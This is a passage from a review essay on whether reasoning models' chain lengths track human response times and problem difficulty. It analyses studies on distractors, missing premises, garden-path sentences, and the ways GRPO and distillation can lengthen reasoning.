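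Hu and Wang treat this difference between formats as a sign that the models follow human difficulty in detail. But a significant effect in one format and a non-significant effect in the other don't show that the two effects differ. The test statistics for people were 2.80 in digits and 1.13 in words. If both effects were measured with equal precision, they differ by about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. This weakens the evidence that people and models agree on this point.

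The carry effect in digits is still modest evidence for the computation hypothesis. A model has to do part of the addition to know that a sum needs a carry, so it is hard to see which surface feature could explain the effect. The most plausible candidate is the size of the digits, since carries are more common with sevens, eights and nines. The result is also hard to reconcile with a fixed template for arithmetic, which would produce the same amount of text for every sum.

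Hu and Wang's result need not contradict that of Vankov and colleagues, who looked at 12 problems and expected "many more tokens" on two-digit sums. Hu and Wang used a larger set and tested mainly whether the difference was in the expected direction. Both reports would be correct if chains for the harder sums were only a few tokens longer.

Comparing the two formats could also directly test whether reasoning length differs between digits and words. A longer chain for digits would count against the computation hypothesis, since the model may have to convert words first. Hu and Wang chart the average length for each format, but they give no token counts in the text and don't test the difference. Their arithmetic comparisons are all between easier and harder sums in the same format. Their results therefore show that length responds a little to the work in a sum, but leave open whether it also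 responds to the digits.

### Failed attempts

Response times and chain lengths are both less reliable measures of difficulty when the solver fails. Wang studied this in people and six open reasoning models, using ARC, the intuitive stories and the relational problems.

Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems could not affect the result. On ARC, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts had chains about 26% longer than their successful ones. (Wang reports these as log differences of 0.241 and −0.234.) On the intuitive stories, the models' failed chains were about 39% longer than their successful ones. People's successful attempts lasted about 10% longer than their failed ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

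Some people who fail ARC problems evidently give up early, while others fail after a long search. Among failed human attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the answer grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. By contrast, the models' failed reasoning chains on ARC contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful chains of the same length.

Relational reasoning fits this pattern less well. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups. When Wang analysed the two groups together on the problems they shared, the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither result for the models is very reliable.

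Each model answered each problem once, so Wang could only compare models that solved a problem with models that failed it, not successful and failed attempts by the same model. But Hassid and colleagues found the same pattern among many answers from one model, so the ARC result is probably not just a difference between models.

These failures affect how we should interpret the correlation of 0.97. On ARC, the task with the longest chains, QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 problems wrong, gpt-oss-120b 322 of 389, and DeepSeek-R1 237 of 298. The chain lengths on ARC therefore partly reflect how long the models continue on problems they fail to solve. Human times on ARC partly reflect grid size, because people have to fill in the answer grid, and larger grids take longer even when the rule is obvious.

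Within ARC, the match between people and models was also fairly weak. The rank correlations between chain length and human time were between 0.16 and 0.30, although with 400 problems even those values are statistically significant. Failed attempts matter much less on easy problems, where people and models both nearly always succeed. Aggarwal and colleagues made their claim about numeric questions for problems in this easy range.

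### Question length and other shared causes

Any factor that increases both human response times and the length of a model's reasoning will make the two correlate, even if it has little to do with how much computation the problem requires. The most obvious candidate is question length, because people take longer to read a longer question and models often restate the question before working on it.

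Question length could explain much of the correlation between human time and tokens across tasks. A sum is a few symbols long, a syllogism is a few short sentences, an intuitive problem is a short story, and an ARC problem is several grids. Ranking these four tasks by question length would give the same order as ranking them by human time or by tokens. Hu and Wang's correlations do not adjust for question length.

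Arthur did make this adjustment, in a study of abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation for something). Each of the 160 problems gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. Arthur timed 120 people on these problems and ran seven reasoning models on them.

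The correlation between question length and human time was 0.67, so length alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in people's times. To remove its effect, Arthur used partial correlations. For chain length C, human time T and question length Q, the partial correlation is

r(C,T | Q) = (r_CT − r_CQ × r_TQ) ÷ √((1 − r_CQ²)(1 − r_TQ²))

Question length alone could produce a correlation as large as the 0.43 that de Varda and colleagues found for syllogisms. If chain length, like human response time, had a correlation of 0.67 with question length, and nothing else connected chain length with response time, the two would have a correlation of 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.45. Their partial correlation, controlling for question length, would be zero.

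In Arthur's data the partial correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. So chains tended to be longer on the stories that took people longer, even among stories of similar length. The models also tended to fail on the same problems as people. People were right 83% of the time on the problems DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 48% of the time, about chance, on those it got wrong.

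Arthur chose abductive problems because their difficulty does not show in their form. With syllogisms, a model could learn that the pattern "some A are not B" is hard and write more whenever it appears. The abductive problems are stories that all have the same layout and two answer options, and few obvious features separate the easy ones from the hard ones. The result is therefore better evidence against the surface hypothesis than the correlations on logic problems, although unusual words or a confusing sentence could still make people respond more slowly and models reason at greater length.

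The correlation also does not seem to depend on special training in reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that Arthur prompted to think step by step, had a partial correlation of 0.20, which was lower than DeepSeek-R1's, but the difference was not significant. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that ordinary models also write more on harder competition problems.

Most of these studies used a single response per problem, which probably makes the correlations look weaker than they are. When Arthur averaged 25 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, sampled at its developer's recommended randomness setting, the model's partial correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Averaging removes some of the variation between attempts, just as averaging response times over many people removes some of the variation between people.

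Reasoning length no longer matches human response times when a task requires hardly any reasoning. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) used invented Italian words to ask which option seemed closest in meaning to a given word. For example, people chose whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" is more like "alcolismo" (alcoholism). Two experiments had 50 items and 60 people each, and the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini with two prompts.

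DeepSeek-R1's chain length had no significant correlation with human response time in either experiment. Of the eight correlations across both models, only one was significant at the 5% level (0.28, for o4-mini). If there were no real effect and the eight tests were independent, at least one would be significant about a third of the time. o4-mini wrote more on items that divided people's opinions, but only in the second experiment, where the answer options were real words.

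This is limited evidence against a general match. With 50 items, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only a little more than half the time. The questions were also nearly uniform, and they relied on a feel for the sound of Italian words that the models mostly lacked. In the first experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini agreed with people no more often than expected by chance. The computation hypothesis makes no clear prediction here, because there is no procedure for deciding what "mavinchi" means. The study suggests that human response time predicts chain length only when both reflect the same source of difficulty.

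### Mathematics and common sense

Another human experiment compared mathematics with common sense directly. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) studied how people deal with questions that lack necessary information. They used 12 school-level mathematics problems and 12 common-sense questions, and half of each set could not be answered. They analysed responses from 83 participants who passed an attention check, each of whom answered six questions.

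Participants took about 1.7 times as long on mathematics as on common-sense questions (95% interval 1.1 to 2.7). If models follow human effort, we should therefore expect longer reasoning chains on mathematics. This would partly justify the threefold gap in chain length calculated for Qwen3-8B between easy mathematics and general questions, though that gap is larger than the human ratio and comes from different questions.

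The human ratio is also uncertain because the recorded time covers the whole task, including typing an answer and an explanation of the steps. Explaining a calculation probably takes more typing than explaining a common-sense answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues separately timed the first decision, whether the question could be answered, but the ratio of 1.7 is for the total time.

In de Varda and colleagues' data, by contrast, people were faster on arithmetic than on intuitive judgements. The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of mathematics. People can do a bare sum in a few seconds, but they have to read a word problem, set it up and solve it in several steps. Both findings are consistent with the computation hypothesis. People, too, answer some mathematical questions faster than some questions about everyday life, so "mathematics" is too broad a category for testing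 the hypothesis.

None of the arithmetic or mathematics problems in these studies has a numeric answer that people simply remember. The question about Russia's time zones does, and according to Aggarwal and colleagues, so do most of the numeric questions that got long chains in their benchmark. For someone who knows the answer, recalling "11" probably takes about as long as recalling the name of a capital city. If models wrote several times as much for the number, human response times would not justify the difference.

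## Experiments that change the wording of a question

When researchers compare a recalled number with a recalled name, they can't be sure the two take equal work. Rewording a single question removes that doubt if the answer and the steps stay the same, and it also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a model averages 400 tokens on one question and 3,000 on another, and a new wording adds 100 tokens to both. A researcher could detect the increase by comparing each question with its reworded version, given enough sampled responses to average out the variation between attempts. The increase would go unnoticed in a comparison between the two questions, which already differ by 2,600 tokens.

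Most of these experiments add text to the question, which the model must at least read. The more work this text requires, the less the results count against the computation hypothesis.

### Irrelevant answer options

Aggarwal and colleagues took the multiple-choice questions from the easy half of OptimalThinkingBench and added irrelevant answer options, varying the total from 4 to 12. Across five Qwen3 models, the average reasoning chain grew by about 42 tokens per option. A straight line fitted the averages closely (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit), so the growth was steady, but this fit explains little about why one question gets a longer chain than another.

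The researchers count this among their evidence that models respond to superficial cues instead of the complexity of the task. Whether they are right depends on whether the task requires rejecting the irrelevant options. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can look for it in the list and ignore everything else, so extra options add only a little reading. It is also reasonable to check every option, in which case each extra option adds a check and the required computation grows noticeably.

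Forty-two tokens are roughly 30 English words, enough to repeat an option and reject it in a sentence or two. The reasoning therefore seems to grow steadily because the model checks the options one by one. If the model instead treated a long list as a sign that the question was hard, we might expect more reasoning of every kind, including rechecking of the original options. Counting how many of the added tokens discuss the added options would help to tell these explanations apart, but Aggarwal and colleagues don't report this.

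The checks are probably unnecessary in either case, because the same five models were on average only 0.3 points more accurate on the multiple-choice questions with thinking on than with it off. The extra tokens can be overthinking even if they record a real check of each option.

Multiple-choice questions do not necessarily get longer chains than open-ended ones. Aggarwal and colleagues found similar lengths for both, even though four options at 42 tokens each would add about 170 tokens. Options probably also save some reasoning, because the model only has to recognise the right answer.

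### Instructions and opening words

Aggarwal and colleagues kept the question the same and ended the prompt with instructions about how to respond. The table shows how three Qwen3 models responded on average. The last row is calculated from the paper's figures for the individual models.

| Added instruction | Thinking tokens, easy questions | Accuracy, easy | Output tokens, hard questions | Accuracy, hard |
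|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,493 | 96.7% | 13,207 | 43.1% |
| Think step by step | 1,638 (+10%) | 96.4% | 13,580 (+3%) | 43.2% |
| Don't overthink | 1,147 (−23%) | 96.7% | 12,424 (−6%) | 42.0% |
| Give only the answer | 1,111 (−26%) | 96.6% | 12,401 (−6%) | 43.2% |

These instructions changed reasoning length, so length does not depend only on the computation a question requires. But the instructions ask for more or less reasoning, so a model that responds to them is following a request and has not necessarily misjudged the question. The results are more useful as a measure of how much length can change without affecting the answer. The instructions changed length by a larger percentage on easy questions, where more of the reasoning is unnecessary. Models told to give only the answer still averaged 1,111 thinking tokens on easy questions, though they may have applied this instruction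 only to the visible reply.

Changing the model's own first word can also affect length. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) kept the question the same and replaced "Okay" or "Alright" at the start of the chain with "To" or "First". In three small open models, the rest of the chain became 3% to 24% shorter, and accuracy changes ranged from −3 to +2 percentage points. The opening word carries no information about the problem, so some of the length must come from habits of phrasing. A question's wording might therefore lengthen the chain just by making the model more likely to start with "Okay". It is unknown whether numeric questions have this effect.

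### Irrelevant mathematics and code

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, added irrelevant mathematics or code to trivial counting questions. In one item, you have an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. The question is how many fruits you have, and the answer to every item in the set is 2. A second set uses Python snippets in place of the probabilities. Each set has 2,500 questions, with one to five distractors each.

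The researchers tested nine reasoning models: three Claude models, three from OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning. In the natural set-up, they let the model decide how much to reason, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

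Gema and colleagues report that reasoning chains got longer as they added distractors, even though the final question stayed the same. They give more detail on accuracy. On the mathematical items, Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its chains got longer. In the natural set-up with five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its chains were shorter than those of the other two models.

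When the distractors were code instead of mathematics, longer reasoning reduced Opus 4's accuracy to about 80% in the controlled set-up, but hardly affected R1's and improved o3's. So mathematical distractors don't always do more harm than code, although they clearly did for R1.

The longer chains are evidence that wording affects reasoning length, but they don't show that the distractors' mathematical content is the cause. Each distractor also makes the prompt longer and gives the model something to rule out. A person might pause over the 61% too, because it concerns the same apple and orange and the question says "calculate." To isolate the effect of the mathematical content, the researchers would have to compare the length of these chains with the length of chains produced by equally long distractors about, say, the colour of the fruit.

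The content of the chains gives some support to the learned-cue hypothesis. Models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to use all the information in the prompt. This habit would help on textbook math problems, where most of the numbers are needed for the solution.

Gema and colleagues tested the idea more directly with 812 questions that resemble famous puzzles. One, which resembles the Birthday Paradox, describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. The models often noted the resemblance and began to apply the paradox's solution. In the controlled set-up, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues attribute this to the extra text making the paradox harder to recognise.

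Accuracy rose with more distractors, though it should have fallen here too if longer prompts simply confused the models. This is good evidence that a familiar framing can mislead a model about what a question needs. It is weaker evidence about reasoning length, because the researchers would also have to show that reasoning got shorter when the paradox became harder to recognise. Some of the questions are also so strange that a model might reasonably suspect the user meant to ask the usual one.

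A familiar puzzle can also shorten a model's reasoning when the remembered answer fits the question, as with the Monty Hall problem in the Nous Research tests. It might lengthen the reasoning when the model remembers a complicated method that does not fit.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural set-up on four other benchmarks, including questions that require several facts and customer-service tasks for a shop. Its distractors were "hard negatives", texts that look relevant but don't help. They increased token use and reduced accuracy. Longer responses did better on two of the four benchmarks without distractors, but worse on all four when distractors were added. A model has to read a plausible but useless text before rejecting it, so more of the added length may be necessary computation here than in the fruit questions.

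### Questions with a missing premise

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) took 582 school word problems from GSM8K that contain two or three numerical conditions and deleted one condition from each. For example, you can't work out how many metres James runs in a week if you know the number of sprints but not the length of each one. People then checked the edited problems and removed any that could still be solved.

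The table shows average response length in tokens, including the visible answer. All the models except GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B are reasoning models. The last column shows the share of responses that noted missing information and either gave no answer or requested the information.

| Model | Original problem | Premise removed | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
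| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models in the table wrote 2.4 to 4.4 times as much on the problems they could not solve, while the ordinary models wrote slightly less. Fan and colleagues also found large increases in QwQ-32B and S1.1-32B, another open reasoning model. But they list identical lengths for both models on the original problems, which is probably a copying error.

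Deleting a numerical condition reduces both the number of digits and the length of the prompt, so neither can explain the increase in reasoning length. The learned-cue hypothesis doesn't explain it well either. A problem with a missing premise still looks like an ordinary school problem, so a model that based its reasoning length on appearance should write about as much as before.

The computation hypothesis makes no clear prediction for unanswerable questions, because no sequence of steps leads to an answer. The model has to do some work to check that it hasn't overlooked anything, but this doesn't take thousands of tokens when the question is "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" and neither a nor b is given. On 50 formulas of this kind, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,757 tokens and declined to answer only 6% of the time, while GPT-4o averaged 338 tokens and declined 70% of the time. R1 averaged fewer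 tokens, 3,200, on a set of 58 solvable competition problems.

On the altered GSM8K questions, 95.5% of R1's chains included doubt that the question had an answer, on average at about the second step. Yet the average number of steps rose from 21 to 54, and the words "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" appeared about 45 times per response instead of 4. These chains resemble the long failed attempts on hard mathematics and visual puzzles. They are long because R1 keeps generating attempts at an answer, even when the chain already contains the reason it can't succeed.

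Other models can pick up this behaviour from very few examples. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a non-reasoning model, on 50 of R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas. Afterwards it wrote much longer responses to GSM8K problems, whether or not a premise was missing, and the gap in length between the two kinds of problem appeared for the first time.

### Sentences that are hard to read

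All the experiments on missing premises use mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović et al., 2025) reports two tests on ordinary English sentences, with no numbers in the examples.

The first experiment used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an interpretation they later have to give up. In "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion," most readers first assume that the secretary typed the memo. The control sentence contains the same words in an easier order: "The memo neared completion while the secretary typed." The question for both sentences is whether the secretary typed the memo, and the expected answer is "not necessarily."

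DeepSeek-R1 answered questions about 114 pairs of garden-path and control sentences in five runs. Its chains were about 200 to 300 tokens longer for the garden-path sentences than for the controls. They were also longer for sentences that people more often got wrong when given five seconds to answer. The rank correlation between chain length and human accuracy was −0.54 for the garden-path sentences and −0.60 for the controls.

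The second test used comparative illusions, which are sentences that sound acceptable but make no sense on reflection, such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did." The control replaces "John" with "boys", which makes it a normal comparison. For both versions, the model had to say who graduated from high school last year. Across 48 pairs, the model's reasoning chains were on average more than 1,000 tokens longer for the illusions than for the controls.

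These results could be an effect of wording, since the two versions of each sentence look very similar. But the extra length is also compatible with the computation hypothesis, because people take longer to read comparative illusions than normal comparisons, and a reader who starts with the wrong interpretation of a garden-path sentence has to analyse it twice. R1 may also have recognised a type of sentence that linguistics textbooks discuss at length, and reproduced part of that discussion.

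More surprisingly, R1's chains for the normal comparisons were most often about 1,000 tokens long, and a second large group had about 3,000. The shorter length is about what R1 wrote on the original school problems in Fan and colleagues' experiment, and the longer one is considerably more. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 often repeated itself, sometimes word for word, as it went back and forth between possible answers. On some of the simpler sentences from the garden-path test, it kept writing after it had reached an answer.

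R1, at least, therefore also produces long reasoning on apparently easy questions outside mathematics. But the control questions are less straightforward than they look. "Who graduated from high school last year?" has several acceptable answers, such as "girls" or "some girls and some boys," and R1 may have used many of its tokens choosing between them, as in the chain that switched between the ozone layer and the stratosphere.

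Translation also changes the wording of a question. Marjanović and colleagues report that R1 seemed to reason for longer in English than in Chinese when they tested its moral and cultural preferences. But the difference is hard to interpret because the same content can take a different number of tokens in each language, and R1 also appealed to different values in the two languages.

### Digits, number words and notation

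We found no experiment that measures how reasoning length changes when only the digits in a question change, when only the equation notation changes, or when the same problem moves between a mathematical and an everyday setting. Hu and Wang come close with sums written in digits and in words, but they did not test the difference in length between the two formats. The claim that numerical tokens in a question trigger long reasoning therefore lacks a direct test.

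Several studies changed numbers, notation or content but measured accuracy rather than reasoning length. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) has the most suitable design for studying length. It inserts an extra clause into school word problems, and in one version it replaces the numbers in that clause with words such as "some". Comparing reasoning length with and without those numbers would show whether digits alone make a model reason for longer.

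*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) tested models only on counting items and found that accuracy depended on the kind of item. For o3, the accuracy gap between the best and worst kinds tended to widen at higher reasoning effort settings, so more reasoning evidently does not make a model less sensitive to the content of a question.

The format of the answer may matter less. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models give a count in digits, in words or with spaces between the digits. Changing the format did not consistently raise or lower the point at which they began to miscount. Gemini-3.7-flash wrote a median of 1,800 reasoning tokens before answering, so the format affected only how it wrote down a count it had already made. These results concern accuracy, so a model could still write more reasoning when the answer has to be a number.

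Changing a problem's notation can also change the work needed to solve it. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), models solved puzzles about number systems in unfamiliar languages. Number words often leave out an operation, as "twenty-three" leaves out "plus". In puzzles with longer made-up words, models did better on average when the operation was unstated than when another unfamiliar word stood for it. The extra word made the structure explicit, but the model also had to decode it. A fair test of equation notation would have to use symbols the model already knows well.

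To test directly whether digits in a question affect reasoning length, one could ask a model for the capital of Peru after a sentence saying that the city's zoo has 340 animals, and again after the same sentence with "many animals". The same pair of sentences could come before a question with a numeric answer, such as how many legs a spider has, to separate the effect of digits in the question from that of a number in the answer. If the lengths of responses to the same question have a standard deviation of 300 tokens, and the effect is similar for all questions, a test with 100 questions and 20 responses to each version would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 27 tokens. At 1,000 tokens per response and $20 per million tokens, the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the test would cost about $80 for questions with numeric answers and the same for questions with non-numeric answers.

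## How mathematics in post-training could lengthen reasoning

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that models write long reasoning chains on easy numeric questions because their post-training concentrates on mathematics. Tests of finished models can't confirm this because they don't show what caused the behavior. Studies of training explain how it could arise, but they also identify other causes of long chains, some of which have little to do with mathematics.

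### From correct answers to long chains

The proposed mechanism starts with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs questions whose answers a program can check. Many of these are mathematics problems. On a hard problem, the model succeeds more often by working through the steps than by guessing, so training makes long reasoning more likely. On an easy problem, long and short attempts both succeed and receive the same reward, so training doesn't discourage the long ones. The model may need to do some work to tell whether a problem is hard, but it can immediately detect digits, equations and phrases such as "how many". It therefore learns to reason at length when a question looks mathematical, even if the question only asks for a number it remembers.

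Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used the kind of reward this argument assumes, which depends only on the final answer. They studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning first. For each question, the model generates a group of responses, and GRPO compares the reward R of each response with the rest of its group:

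A = (R − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A is called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the model answers an easy question correctly eight times out of eight, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The question then has no effect on the model, whether the answers took 50 tokens or 5,000.

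The formula also poses a problem for the proposed mechanism. GRPO compares responses to the same question, and Hassid and colleagues found that the shorter responses to a question are more often right, so reinforcement learning on their models should shorten the chains. But those models had already finished training and wrote thousands of tokens even on easy problems. A model at the start of training may write only a few lines, and at that stage more working helps, as it did on Zhang and colleagues' graded arithmetic. The mechanism is therefore more plausible early in training than late. Later training may even reverse it, which would fit the finding that DeepScaleR-1.5B wrote less on AIME problems after further training on competition mathematics.

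### An invented example

Consider a made-up training set of 1,000 questions. Of the 700 that look mathematical, 600 are hard and 100 easy. Of the other 300, 20 are hard and 280 easy. On a hard question, the model is right 70% of the time after a long chain of 1,000 tokens and 30% of the time after a short chain of 100. On an easy question, it is right 98% of the time either way. All of these numbers are hypothetical.

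The model could reason at length whenever a question looks mathematical, or whenever it judges the question to be hard. We assume this judgement is right 90% of the time for both hard and easy questions. The table shows the average reward per question for these two rules and for two that ignore the question. Where there is a length penalty, it is 0.0001 per token, so a long chain loses 0.1 and a short one loses 0.01. In the last two columns, the training set includes an additional 1,000 easy numeric questions.

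| When the model writes a long chain | Correctness only | Cost per token | Easy numeric questions added | Cost and added questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.806 | 0.706 | 0.893 | 0.793 |
| If the question looks mathematical | 0.798 | 0.725 | 0.889 | 0.803 |
| If it judges the question to be hard | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.881 | 0.839 |
| Never | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.769 | 0.759 |

When the reward depends only on correctness, a model that sets reasoning length by a question's appearance gets more reward than one that sets it by estimated difficulty. The first gives short chains to only 20 hard questions, while the second gives them to 62. The first also gives needlessly long chains to 100 easy mathematical questions, but this doesn't lower its reward.

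Choosing length by appearance still earns more reward if we add only the penalty for long chains, because few of the questions that look mathematical are easy. It also earns more if we add only the easy numeric questions, because long chains on them are not penalised. Choosing length by judged difficulty earns more only when we make both changes. This result depends on the invented numbers. For example, a model that recognised more than 97% of the hard questions would do better by following difficulty even if only correctness counted.

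In the first column, the best rule is to reason at length about everything, so the reward alone doesn't explain why a model would stay brief on history questions. The starting point of training might explain it. If the model begins with short chains, switching to long ones raises its success rate by 34 percentage points on questions that look mathematical and by less than 3 points on the others. Training therefore pushes about 13 times harder towards long chains on the mathematical-looking questions, and it may end before the weaker push has much effect.

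### How much of the training data is mathematics

Many open research projects train on mathematics alone. Liu and colleagues used four sets of questions for reinforcement learning, all mathematical: 57,000 problems from several collections, 12,000 competition problems, 8,000 school word problems and 2,000 basic arithmetic questions. OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of questions with reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1, covers code, science and puzzles as well as mathematics.

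The share is harder to establish for the models in OptimalThinkingBench. Developers of closed models such as o3 do not release their training data, and developers who publish a model's weights may still withhold its data. Liu and colleagues do not give the share for DeepSeek-R1, and the other training studies discussed below do not give it for Qwen3 or Magistral, two of the model families that wrote the most on easy questions. These studies therefore document the premise for research runs, but it remains an assumption for the models whose behaviour it is supposed to explain.

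To interpret a published figure for the share of mathematics in post-training data, readers would also need to know whether it was measured in examples or tokens. If half of the examples are mathematics problems with 5,000-token solutions and the other half are general questions with 500-token answers, mathematics makes up 50% of the examples but about 91% of the response tokens.

More importantly, the total share of mathematics may be the wrong figure to look for. In the invented example, adding easy numeric questions raises the share of questions that look mathematical from 70% to 85%, but once tokens are penalized, it also makes appearance a worse guide than judged difficulty. Under the learned-cue hypothesis, a model could therefore train on a lot of mathematics without learning to overthink numeric questions, if enough of it was easy and long answers carried some penalty.

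### The length bias in GRPO

Part of the growth in reasoning length during training may come from the way GRPO adds up tokens. Without a step that limits the size of each update, the quantity that GRPO maximises is

J = (1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ ρᵢₜ × Aᵢ

Here G is the number of responses in the group, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Each token in response i therefore has weight Aᵢ ÷ |oᵢ|, which gets smaller as the response gets longer.

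Suppose a group has two right responses and two wrong ones, and each pair has one response of 500 tokens and one of 2,000. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right responses have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Each token then has a weight of +0.002 in the short right response, +0.0005 in the long right one, −0.002 in the short wrong one and −0.0005 in the long wrong one. Training favours the short right response over the long one, and discourages the long wrong response less than the short one. Liu and colleagues conclude that right answers tend to get shorter and wrong answers longer.

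They propose a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They compared the two versions by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on problems from MATH. With both, responses grew longer as rewards rose. With GRPO, responses kept growing after the rise in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and the model trained with it gave much shorter wrong answers on five mathematics tests.

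So the formula accounts for only part of the increase. Under Dr. GRPO, responses still get longer as rewards rise, as would be expected if longer reasoning leads to higher rewards. The bias also appears outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't divide by response length, and found that all five divided by it anyway.

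Whether responses grow or shrink overall depends on how often the model is wrong. *RL in Name Only?*, a 2025 analysis of GRPO, reports that a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right responses. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a hard training set produces more wrong attempts, which favours longer responses until the model can solve most of the questions. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect on GRPO is small when right and wrong responses are roughly balanced, but that the effect is stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens.

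This bias could teach a model to write long chains for mathematics even if long attempts were no more successful than short ones. Suppose a developer trains on only hard mathematics problems, so that most early attempts fail, but uses easier questions in other subjects. The formula would then lengthen responses to the mathematics problems and shorten the others. If the model learned to associate longer responses with mathematical wording, it would write more on easy numeric questions too. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation either. If it is right, the developer could correct the formula instead of changing the questions.

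Some of the behavior seen in long reasoning can exist before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and went back to check its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but those responses were not necessarily more accurate.

### Imitating long solutions

Fine-tuning can change reasoning length without any reward. In *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted problems of the same difficulty by the length of their worked solutions, from about 1,500 tokens to about 12,000. For each length, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 300 examples and tested it on MATH500. The table compares the average response length, in tokens, of the copies trained on the shortest and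 longest solutions.

| Length of training solutions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 tokens | 2,148 | 8,247 |
| 12,000 tokens | 4,716 | 15,695 |

Both models answered the same test problems, so the roughly twofold difference in how much they wrote comes from the training examples they imitated. The training problems had the same level of difficulty, although those with longer solutions may still need more steps. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to nearly 93%, so some of the extra length was useful.

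Example solutions eight times as long only doubled the length of the responses, so the models did not simply copy the length of their examples. In both models, wrong answers were more than three times as long as right ones, presumably because they came mostly from harder problems and failed attempts. Training seems to have changed the overall length of responses but left much of the variation between problems in place.

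Shen and colleagues also tested whether the training problems had to be hard. They compared two training sets whose examples had solutions of similar total length. Each example was a single hard problem in one set and a pair of unrelated easier problems in the other. The 32-billion-parameter models trained on each set both solved 33.3% of the AIME 2024 problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to write long chains of reasoning from easier problems if the training examples are long enough.

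Mathematics may therefore matter mainly because its worked solutions are long, and long history essays might have the same effect. Shen and colleagues' final training set, Long1K, consists entirely of mathematics problems, 800 joined pairs and 200 single ones. A model fine-tuned on it scored 71.1% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, so training on mathematics alone didn't prevent good results elsewhere. But the detailed comparison of response lengths covers only MATH500, so it doesn't show whether long mathematical examples also lengthen answers in other subjects.

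### Distillation and human response times

Developers often make small reasoning models by distillation, which means fine-tuning them on reasoning chains written by a larger model. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined how distillation affects the match between reasoning length and human response times. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and tested six smaller models trained on its chains, with the arithmetic, logic, relational and intuitive problems from de Varda and colleagues' study. The table shows the average correlation between log token count and log human response time.

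| Models | Average correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Six ordinary models, before distillation | 0.53 |
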